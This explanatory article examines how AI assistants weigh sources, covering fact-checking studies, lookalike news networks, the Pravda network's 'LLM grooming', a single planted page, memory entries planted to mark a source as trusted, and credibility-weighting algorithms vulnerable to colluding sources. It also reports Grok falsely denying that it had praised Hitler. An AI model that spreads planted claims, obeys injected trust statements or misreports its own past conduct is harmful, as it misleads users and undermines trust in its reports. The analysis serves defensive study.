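xAI responded with a new rule, which Willison quotes. For questions about Grok's "own identity, behavior, or preferences", the rule said that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted". Grok should instead represent the identity it already knew and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", so a user's explicit request for a search was not supposed to make a difference.

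This is a sensible fix for questions about identity. xAI decides what its product is called, so searching for Grok's surname can hardly improve the answer. The rule breaks the loop at the search step, which is more reliable than expecting Grok to recognise every joke about itself. It also prevents strangers from redefining Grok by posting about it.

Questions about Grok's past behaviour are different, because xAI can't settle them by declaring an answer. A model doesn't normally remember what it wrote to other users, and its training data usually ends before its release. If somebody asks whether Grok praised Hitler last week, outside reports may be the only evidence Grok has. Without them, it has to answer from its general picture of itself, which xAI shaped, and it may deny a true accusation as confidently as a false one.

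Grok had already issued such a denial on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. It said that it "never made comments praising Hitler", according to Newsio's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025), and also that it could not "confirm or deny" making the statements. xAI added its rule several days later, so the rule can't have caused the denial. But following the rule literally would risk the same error, because it tells Grok to trust its own knowledge over reports of its behaviour.

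The rule also creates a conflict of interest, whatever xAI intended, because the company benefits if Grok disregards criticism of Grok. A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems. Grok could take its name and maker from the system prompt, but search for reports when users ask about its past behavior and attribute what it finds. For example, it could truthfully say, "News outlets reported that Grok called itself MechaHitler in July 2025," without adopting the name. xAI could also put a dated list of known incidents in the prompt, though users would then depend on the company's version of events. It is unclear whether xAI still uses the original rule.

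### Assistants as fact-checkers

Fact-checking is a common use of assistants on X. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In their comparison on 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

The professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so this result doesn't imply an error rate of more than 40%. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better than the public account, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. In a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (59.3%) (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*).

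That standard is easy to meet when the professionals disagree so often. Comparing the two assistants gives firmer evidence of error. On 13.6% of the posts that both rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong.

Users often can't tell whether an answer is based on a newspaper report or an anonymous post. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of the answers they analysed named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

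Wars are especially difficult because users ask about pictures and the facts change by the hour. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Grok misidentified the time and place of footage and gave different answers in different languages, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026). In one case reported by RTÉ, Grok placed a real video from Tehran in Italy because it identified "Italian tricolor flags", which have the same three colours as Iran's. These examples aren't a random sample, so they don't give an error rate.

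Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes two errors Grok made about a fire in Glasgow. Grok repeated a post's false claim that a video of the fire was filmed in Tel Aviv. It also misidentified a real photo of the fire as AI-generated. Greater distrust of posts might have prevented the first error but made the second more likely.

Grok's mistakes can themselves go viral. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI*, Grok wrongly said that real footage of a 2025 protest, aired by MSNBC, was from 2017, and the error spread among people who trusted the chatbot.

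Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI said in a statement quoted in News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that the answers that looked most professional and had the most impressive citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

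Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. Grok scored lowest, but these results aren't enough to blame X, because Claude scored almost as low and isn't built into X.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested several assistants on false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal feuds. It asked about them before and after publishing its articles on them, and multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. The errors after publication are more worrying because they suggest that a correction helps only if the assistant finds it, connects it to the question and treats it as reliable.

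### Where assistants and posts did well

Assistants have also done well against false claims, at least when the claims weren't brand new. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. One false claim was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

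The narratives had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had fact-checked them, so the chatbots probably had more reliable material to find than Grok did in the first hours after the airport video appeared.

Full Fact's later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, supports the same conclusion. Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation on sensitive civic topics such as asylum support, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

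In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines.

Social posts are sometimes right before the press has confirmed anything. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing 160 children and five staff members. Videos from the school spread online, but other users claimed the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, began checking the videos within hours and traced key footage to the school. Other media later cited its findings, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

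An assistant that rejected all social posts would have dismissed genuine evidence of the strike. Grok instead cited Factnameh repeatedly when users asked about Minab, and by 8 April it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. ASL19, which runs Factnameh, has an interest in showing its influence, and the count doesn't measure how many replies were correct. Still, the case shows how an assistant can use a feed well, by taking footage from posts and verification from someone who checked it.

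Doubt about a post is also weak evidence that it is false. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. That figure relies on Grok's own judgement, but Perplexity's judgements on a sample of 600 requests gave a similar figure, 50.2%.

### What do Community Notes add?

Community Notes is X's system for crowd corrections. Volunteers write notes on posts, and X displays a note if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Grok can read these notes. DFRLab found that Grok began citing the note on the airport video within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the video. Grok's accuracy improved, although some replies still described the video as real.

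Most questionable posts never get a displayed note, and only 3.3% of those in Wack and Warren's main sample had one. Grok typically replied to a request in 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. Only 5.7% of displayed notes were visible before somebody asked Grok. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found a similar sequence in 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. Among posts that eventually received a helpful note, 85.7% had users asking Grok before the note became visible.

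X also doesn't display notes that say a post is accurate, though its rules allow contributors to write them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts Wack and Warren studied. An assistant that sees only displayed notes therefore gets warnings but no confirmations.

An assistant should not treat a missing note on an X post as confirmation. X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true. If those verdicts are right, a displayed note multiplies the odds that a post is false by 7.0 ÷ 1.6, or about 4.4. A missing note multiplies them by 93.0 ÷ 98.4, or about 0.95, so it is very weak evidence that the post is true.

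Community Notes have a wider audience than Grok's replies. A displayed note appears under the post for everyone, whereas Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply received only 44 views. But Grok may be reducing the supply of notes. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the levels they estimated for Community Notes without Grok in the three months after Grok's launch.

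AI programs have filled part of the gap. Their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January. According to the title of a later Indicator article, cited in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), eight bots write half of all notes. This could make notes less useful as an independent check on Grok, because a bot that searches the same posts as Grok may repeat its mistake. But contributors still have to rate a note helpful before X displays it, a check that Grok's replies don't go through.

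## How do outsiders exploit the trust an assistant places in sources?

The people whose false posts misled Grok were mostly trying to reach other people on X. Some publishers now target the assistants themselves by working out what an assistant trusts and supplying it.

Outsiders can exploit an assistant's trust because the assistant can't observe reliability directly. Its trust rules have to rely on features that are easier to check, such as a page's appearance, its domain or the number of other pages that agree with it. Such a feature is informative only while reliable pages have it more often than unreliable ones. Suppose 90% of reliable pages about a city's trams look like a local newspaper, and only 10% of unreliable pages do. Looking like a newspaper then multiplies the odds that a page is reliable by 90 ÷ 10 = 9. If imitators raise the second figure to 60%, the factor drops to 1.5,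 even though the real newspapers are as good as before. Features that are easy to copy, such as a newspaper's layout, lose their value faster than those that take years to build, such as a long record of accurate reporting.

### Websites that look like local newspapers

Fake local newspapers are older than chatbots. According to the Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre that began studying them in 2019, a single network, Metric Media, had more than 1,200 sites. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described at least 51 more, with names like the *Milwaukee Metro Times*. These sites mixed short items about local sports teams with political news slanted towards Democrats.

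In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of how chatbots treat partisan sites that look like local news. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, so it has an interest in the subject. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site. ChatGPT did so most often, in 70.8% of its answers (17 of 24), and Grok least often, in 29.2% (7 of 24). With so few answers per chatbot, the smaller gaps mean little. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7%, for example, differ by two answers.

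NewsGuard's prompts involved sites it already knew about, so the 48.2% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots cite these sites when people ask ordinary election questions. The audit is more informative about what chatbots do once they have found such a site. Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

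A partisan site can be accurate, and a campaign's own website is a good source for what a candidate promises, but readers can't allow for a bias they don't know about. In Alaska's Senate race, a left-leaning publisher, American Independent Media, ran *The Alaska Independent*, while the Republican-aligned group One Nation ran *The Alaska Navigator*. Neither site's name shows its political leaning. A real local outlet, the *Juneau Independent*, traced both sites to their owners and also had to explain that it had no connection with the similarly named *Alaska Independent*.

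Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard observed that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which gave search engines more of their pages to find. This is a more likely explanation for the gap than political bias in the models. In experiments, models have favoured well-known left-leaning outlets, but that preference depends on the outlets' reputations, and a new site with a neutral name has none.

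A month later, NPR found a network of websites that seems to have been built with chatbots in mind from the start. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* claims to report on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann.

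The security firm VisionHeight linked the *Beacon* to 36 other sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that all but one of the 37 were registered within eight minutes. The sites explicitly allow a long list of the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. One of the candidates the sites promote and the Democrats' House campaign committee both denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

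ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers to NPR's 37 questions. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven times. The search step may explain much of the difference. Google said that its AI features rely on its search ranking, and that it had detected a policy violation and acted on it. Before Google acted, at least one of the sites had appeared on its first page of results, above the established election reference site Ballotpedia. Some of the difference may also be chance, because NPR asked each question only once. But NPR repeated one query five times after OpenAI had responded to its findings, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time.

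An instruction to prefer local news would have made this worse, since the *Beacon* claims to be a local news site. An instruction to prefer detailed sources would not have helped either. McCann's plan may have been the most detailed one online, but a site that covers one candidate makes that candidate look better prepared than rivals who have no such site. The assistant needed to know who had published the page and what else they had published, which a single article rarely shows.

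Researchers disagree about how wrong the practice is. Most of the sites publish openly partisan content and link to sources such as congressional voting records. Patrick Warren of Clemson University told NPR that disguised advertising has a long history. Renée DiResta, who studies influence campaigns at Georgetown University, found it understandable that campaigns write for chatbots, but said that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. She thought the operators should at least disclose that the sites are connected.

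### Borrowed names

An outsider who impersonates a particular source, rather than imitating a type of source as a lookalike newspaper does, can benefit from a reputation that the model learned in training. The model can resist this only if it can match names and addresses to the right organisations.

Khan and colleagues found gaps in what models know about sources. When GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, chose between equivalent news stories, it picked the one from Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the outlet appeared under its own name, but 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X account. A model with no preference would pick it 50% of the time, so the handle removed nearly all of the outlet's advantage. Its ordinary web address did not cause this loss.

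The preference therefore seems to depend on whether the label resembles a name the model recognises, not on who is behind it. Other results from the study support this, since models generally treated an outlet's different names alike if the names looked similar. In this case the model failed to recognise a genuine account. An impersonator would rely on the opposite error, in which the model treats a fake account as genuine because it recognises the name. Khan and colleagues warn of that risk but didn't test it with fake accounts. A larger model may also connect handles and brands more reliably.

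In the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, one question was about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

Meta AI said that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end of its answer. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, thought this was better than no warning but doubted that it excused an answer that had already repeated the false claim several times. An operator's list of reputable outlets that included *Le Point* would not have prevented the error, because Meta AI accepted without checking that the report came from the magazine. Looking for the report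 on the magazine's own site would have been a better test.

### Trusted sites that strangers can write on

It is harder to get a lookalike site past a list of approved domains, because software can compare addresses exactly. But the list covers everything on a domain, including whatever outsiders publish there. Listing the Icelandic portal Vísir, for example, would cover the opinion pieces that members of the public contribute. An outsider gains more from getting a text onto a listed site when the assistant's list is shorter.

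Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit most of it and many assistants cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links on Wikipedia to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. If an assistant takes a claim from a Wikipedia article that cites one of these sites, and then cites only the article, the reader has to follow the article's link to see where the claim came from. A filter that blocks the network's domains would not catch the claim, because the assistant never visits those domains.

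Pravda's content also appeared directly in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. DFRLab found that the answers left out the network's links to Russia, even though they cited reports that proved those links.

### Copies and gaps: the Pravda network

The Pravda network is named after the Russian word for "truth" and is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. In 2024 its roughly 150 sites published about 3.6 million articles, or almost 10,000 a day. It produces little original material. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it republishes content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that appear independent of one another.

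Publishing the same claim on many pages would be an effective way to exploit an assistant that counts agreement, since repetition bias can make 20 copies of one ministry's statement look like 20 reasons to believe it. Publishing in volume could also exploit data voids, which are queries on which little reliable material exists. Even a few pages can dominate the results for such a query, and a network that publishes on everything will sometimes be the only source on a topic.

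Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots. In their audit for NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The audit drew wide attention, and targeting chatbots in this way became known as "LLM grooming".

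Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures a few weeks later. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, all older models by now. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five concerned details that only Pravda's sites had published, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came from Copilot.

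Alyukov and colleagues found that 14 of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from prompts about obscure details, and none from prompts about widely debunked claims. If the network had corrupted chatbots in general, they should also have cited its sites on well-covered topics. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda mainly when they find nothing better.

They also criticised NewsGuard's audit for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. Both objections are fair, and the choice of prompts could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. A third objection, that NewsGuard mixed up repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation, is less convincing. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the audit counted debunked claims separately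 and put them at nearly half of all answers.

The grooming and data-void explanations can be reconciled. Alyukov and colleagues show that the network did not drown out existing good coverage. But an invented story starts out in a data void, because careful journalists have no reason to cover something that didn't happen. A network that keeps inventing or spreading such stories will therefore fill data voids even if it doesn't mean to, so citation patterns can't show whether it intends to. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as the targeting of data voids, which makes the two explanations the same. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a void artificially.

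The two sides also mean partly different things by grooming. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote mainly about material that chatbots retrieve, while Alyukov and colleagues define grooming as getting material into training data. A chatbot that learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing a source, so counting citations would miss it. But only 5% of answers in this test supported the false claims, so this can't have happened often.

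Alyukov and colleagues doubt that many users would meet such content, since it takes a very specific question, a poorly covered topic and a chatbot whose safeguards fail. They add that Kremlin campaigns tend to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, which is a good reason to discount Dougan's boast. But specific questions on poorly covered topics are fairly common outside geopolitics. Few reporters cover city council races, for example, and when NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the *Wolverine State Report*, another of VisionHeight's 37 sites, every time.

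Four of the 34 chatbot answers that cited Pravda used the link to support the false claim. Of the other 30, only one warned that the site was a source of disinformation, and about a third presented its story as one of the "conflicting reports". Any rule that asks for balance carries this risk, because an assistant that has to represent every side can end up including one that somebody made up.

A government that controls the press at home can do more than Pravda, because it can remove competing accounts as well as multiply its own. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. The effect probably comes more from training data than from search.

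### A single planted page

One person can fill a data void with a single page. In 2026, the journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up claim on a personal page, and assistants repeated it within a day. He didn't need to imitate a newspaper or get onto a trusted site, because nobody else had written about the subject to contradict him.

His experiment shows that planting a claim can be very easy, but he chose the easiest kind to plant, one that no other source covered. If he had published a false opening date for the tram line, an assistant would probably have found the newspaper's report as well. An instruction to prefer reputable sources would not have helped with his page, because the assistant had no other source to prefer. The operator would have to say what the assistant should do when it finds nothing reliable, such as name its only source or decline to answer.

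beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's finding that the ten leading chatbots refused 31% of its questions about controversial news in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of answers with false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard thought the two changes were connected, which is consistent with the numbers. If the chatbots did equally well in 2025 on the questions they would have answered in 2024, 18 of every 100 questions would still go wrong, and the other 17 errors would come from the 31 questions they used to refuse. They would then be wrong on 17 ÷ 31, or 55%, of those. That is plausible if they had been refusing the hardest questions, but NewsGuard also tested different false claims each year, so the questions may have become harder.

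Gemini avoided the lookalike newspapers in NPR's October test, but a voter who got one of its seven refusals learned nothing about the candidates.

### Do chatbots do worse than search engines?

People who distrust a chatbot's sources may turn to a search engine, but outsiders have been trying to manipulate search engines for much longer. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared the two using 15 false narratives spread by China, Iran, Russia or their allies. For each narrative, they wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true and asked why it had happened. NewsGuard put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

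NPR checked three things in each AI answer: whether it began with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, and one that did none counted as a complete failure. Anything in between was "muddled", like Meta AI's answer about *Le Point*. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives.

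To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false narrative at all. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the narrative uncritically. This standard is lenient for search engines, because one good link anywhere on the first page was enough to pass, even if few people would have clicked on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

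Like the search results below them, the AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but they failed more often. Google's summaries usually debunked the narratives, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on few cases. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

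The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines listed them, so avoiding propaganda sites does not explain why they did better. In some cases they seem to have read those sites more critically. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Tracing a claim in this way is the right response when many sources repeat it from a single origin. Claude was less successful at this, and state-aligned sources appeared more often in its answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in those that succeeded.

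Chatbots look much better in these results than in the audits of lookalike newspapers, probably mainly because fact-checks of the narratives already existed, while few people had written about a network of sites that was five weeks old. In a working paper cited by NPR, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can reject a false story by finding evidence against it, but the articles about McCann may have contained nothing false, so ChatGPT had to notice who was behind them to treat them properly.

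### Trust statements in an assistant's memory

An outsider can also try to change the assistant's rule for trusting sources instead of satisfying it. Many assistants have a memory, which keeps notes about the user between conversations. Microsoft reported in 2026 that third parties were getting assistants to store statements in memory that described a particular source as trusted.

A statement planted in an assistant's memory can gain authority it lacked on a web page. If a ticket seller's website says "this is a trusted source for tram tickets", an assistant that follows OpenAI's rules should treat the sentence as the seller's claim. But memories are supposed to record what the user wants, so once the same sentence is saved as one, the assistant may read it as the user's own preference, which ranks just below the operator's instructions. The planted memory may also affect every later answer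 about tickets, whereas a planted page can influence an answer only when a search finds it. The citations would not show the memory's influence.

Models may be particularly susceptible to this wording. In earlier experiments, telling models what to prefer worked better than telling them to have no preference, and some models adopted wrong answers much more often from a source that the prompt described as reliable. These results suggest that an instruction to ignore planted preferences would be a weak defence, but they don't show how well the attack works, because nobody in those experiments planted the statement in a memory.

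An assistant can't identify a planted note about which source to trust by its wording, because users write such notes themselves. Someone who trusts the local newspaper on trams might well ask the assistant to remember that, and the assistant should. A planted note can be identical except for who wrote it, so the assistant needs to record where each note came from, and the user needs a way to see and delete notes.

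## Can source credibility be computed or enforced instead of instructed?

An instruction leaves the model to decide how much each source should count, but software can make that decision instead. In credibility weighting, software gives each source a number that affects how the source is ranked, how the model reads it, or how much its claims count in a vote. Software can also remove some sources before the model sees them. The numbers or the choice of sources to remove may still be wrong, so it helps to know what correct weights would look like.

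### How much should each source count?

Suppose some sources say that the tram line opened on 14 June and others say that it didn't. Each source is right with a known probability p, the sources make their mistakes independently, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 how to make the fewest errors in this situation, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The best method is a vote in which each source has the weight

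w = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a social media post that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If five such posts contradict the better source, their combined weight of 2.03 is too small to outweigh it, but a sixth post raises the total to 2.43, which is enough. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its support counts against a claim.

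Six posts outvote the better source only if all six agree, which is unusual when four in ten posts are wrong. Berend and Kontorovich prove that the chance of a wrong decision depends mainly on the sum of (p − ½) × w over all sources, where p is the probability that a source is right and w is the weight of its vote. The better source, which is right 90% of the time, adds 0.88 to this sum and each post adds about 0.04, so on average it takes about 22 independent posts to replace the better source.

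If the six posts are copies of one another, they are a single piece of evidence with a weight of 0.41, and the better source should easily outweigh them. Software that counts them separately gives them a combined weight of 2.43, the weight of a source that is right 92% of the time. This error is as harmful as rating a source at 92% when it is right only 60% of the time.

Copying is often partial or uncertain. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes DEPEN, a 2009 method that reduces the votes of suspected copiers. It multiplies a source's vote by 1 − c × d for each earlier source it may have copied, where d is the probability that one depends on the other and c is the probability that a copier copied this value. If d is 0.9 and c is 0.8, the second copy counts for 0.28 of a vote and the third for 0.08. All six copies together count for about 1.4 votes. Estimating d is the hard part.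 Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts, because two accurate sources will agree without copying.

In practice, the reliability p also has to be estimated. A source that has been right three times out of three has an estimated p of 1 and so an infinite weight, which is absurd. For short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight p − ½, which is safer but makes less use of a very good source. It gives the 90% source a weight of 0.4 and each post 0.1, so five posts are enough to outvote the source.

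### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Checking every source's record by hand would take a lot of work, so researchers in a field called truth discovery try to infer reliability from how sources agree and disagree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) summarises the principle: sources that often give true information get high weights, and information from sources with high weights counts as true. This is circular, so most methods start with a guess, then alternate between updating the weights and updating what counts as true until the results stop changing.

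Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted this approach to language models. They extended a method from Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, for combining the answers of workers whose skill is unknown. Their version works as follows:

1. Write test questions based on the sources' documents. The model answers each question from one source's documents at a time, or replies "I don't know".
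2. Give every source a weight of 1.
3. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and pick the answer with the highest total.
4. Set each source's reliability r to the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
5. Change each source's weight to N × r − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 3 until the weights settle.

In an example of the procedure from Li and colleagues, three sources name the birthplaces of six politicians, and Source 2 is right every time.

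| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A simple majority vote gets Obama's birthplace wrong and ties on Gandhi's. Li and colleagues show truth discovery getting all six birthplaces right, but with the five steps above, the result depends on how the tie is broken. If the tie goes to Porbandar, Sources 1, 2 and 3 match 2, 5 and 4 of the winning answers, and their new weights are 0, 1.5 and 1. Source 2 then outvotes the other two on Obama, and the procedure gets all six right. If the tie goes to Mumbai, Source 3 gets the weight of 1.5 instead, and the procedure accepts all of its answers, including the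 wrong one that Washington was born in Maryland.

A single tie matters much less with the 200 questions that Hwang and colleagues used. But the example shows that repeating the steps can amplify a source's early lead, whether or not that lead is warranted.

A language model may answer from memory when a source's documents don't cover the question, so the source gets credit for an answer it didn't supply. In one test, Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, gave the correct answer 26% of the time when the documents were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues cut this to 4% by using a second program that substituted "I don't know" for answers the documents didn't support.

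The test of the full method used nine simulated sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source had material on 60% of the questions. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B answered correctly.

| Bad sources out of nine | Equal votes | Estimated weights | True reliabilities as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

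The estimated weights did almost as well as the true reliabilities. The software consulted sources from most to least reliable and stopped after four had answered. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the computation per question by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news, using Google News to check their claims. The politicians scored 0.18 and 0.54, compared with 0.17 and 0.61 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The X account scored 0.66, compared with 0.74 from a manual check. The method judged about 94% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the account's posts, because fewer sources had covered such recent events. Google News could probably find published fact-checks of many of the politicians' claims, so this was a fairly easy test.

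### When the majority colludes

The method worked with seven bad sources out of nine because each bad source picked at random from nine wrong answers. They rarely supported the same one, so two good sources that agreed could often outvote them.

Colluding sources would give the same wrong answer. Suppose five of the nine sources do this on every question and the other four are always right. The wrong answer wins every vote in the first round, so the five colluding sources get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 8, while the four honest ones get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds don't change these scores. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this case, but the Pravda network works in a similar way.

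An attacker could also succeed without a majority. A fake local newspaper could report sports results accurately and lie only about one candidate. If 95 of 100 test questions concerned sport, it could score 0.95, and that weight would also apply to its political stories. Separate weights for each subject would help but would require more test questions. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a reliable account may start spreading falsehoods after somebody hacks it. Their method calculates weights in advance, so it would miss the change until the next update.

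Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, also relied on agreement, but they scored the retrieved documents directly and needed no record for each source. They measured how far apart the documents were in meaning, using the same kind of numerical representation as Evrópuvefur's search. They assumed that an unseen "true" document exists and that credible documents lie close to it. For documents 1, 2 and 3, the estimated distance of document 1 from the truth is

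½ × (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)

where d₁₂ is the average squared distance between documents 1 and 2, and so on. A document's credibility is 1 divided by its estimated distance. If documents 1 and 2 are 2 apart and both are 6 from document 3, the estimated distances are 1, 1 and 5, and the credibility scores are 1, 1 and 0.2.

The formula gives the same scores if document 3 is the only accurate one. Copies make the problem worse. If documents 1 and 2 are identical, their estimated distance from the truth is zero and their credibility is infinite. Larger sets of documents reduce this effect, but the method still tends to give copied documents higher scores. It may also be poor at distinguishing two otherwise similar pages when one says 14 June and the other 28 June, because their overall meaning is nearly the same.

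CrEst improved accuracy in most tests on small models from 2023 and 2024. On a common set of search questions, putting its scores in the prompt and combining several answers raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.3%. The same approach lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on another set from 26.6% to 22.6%.

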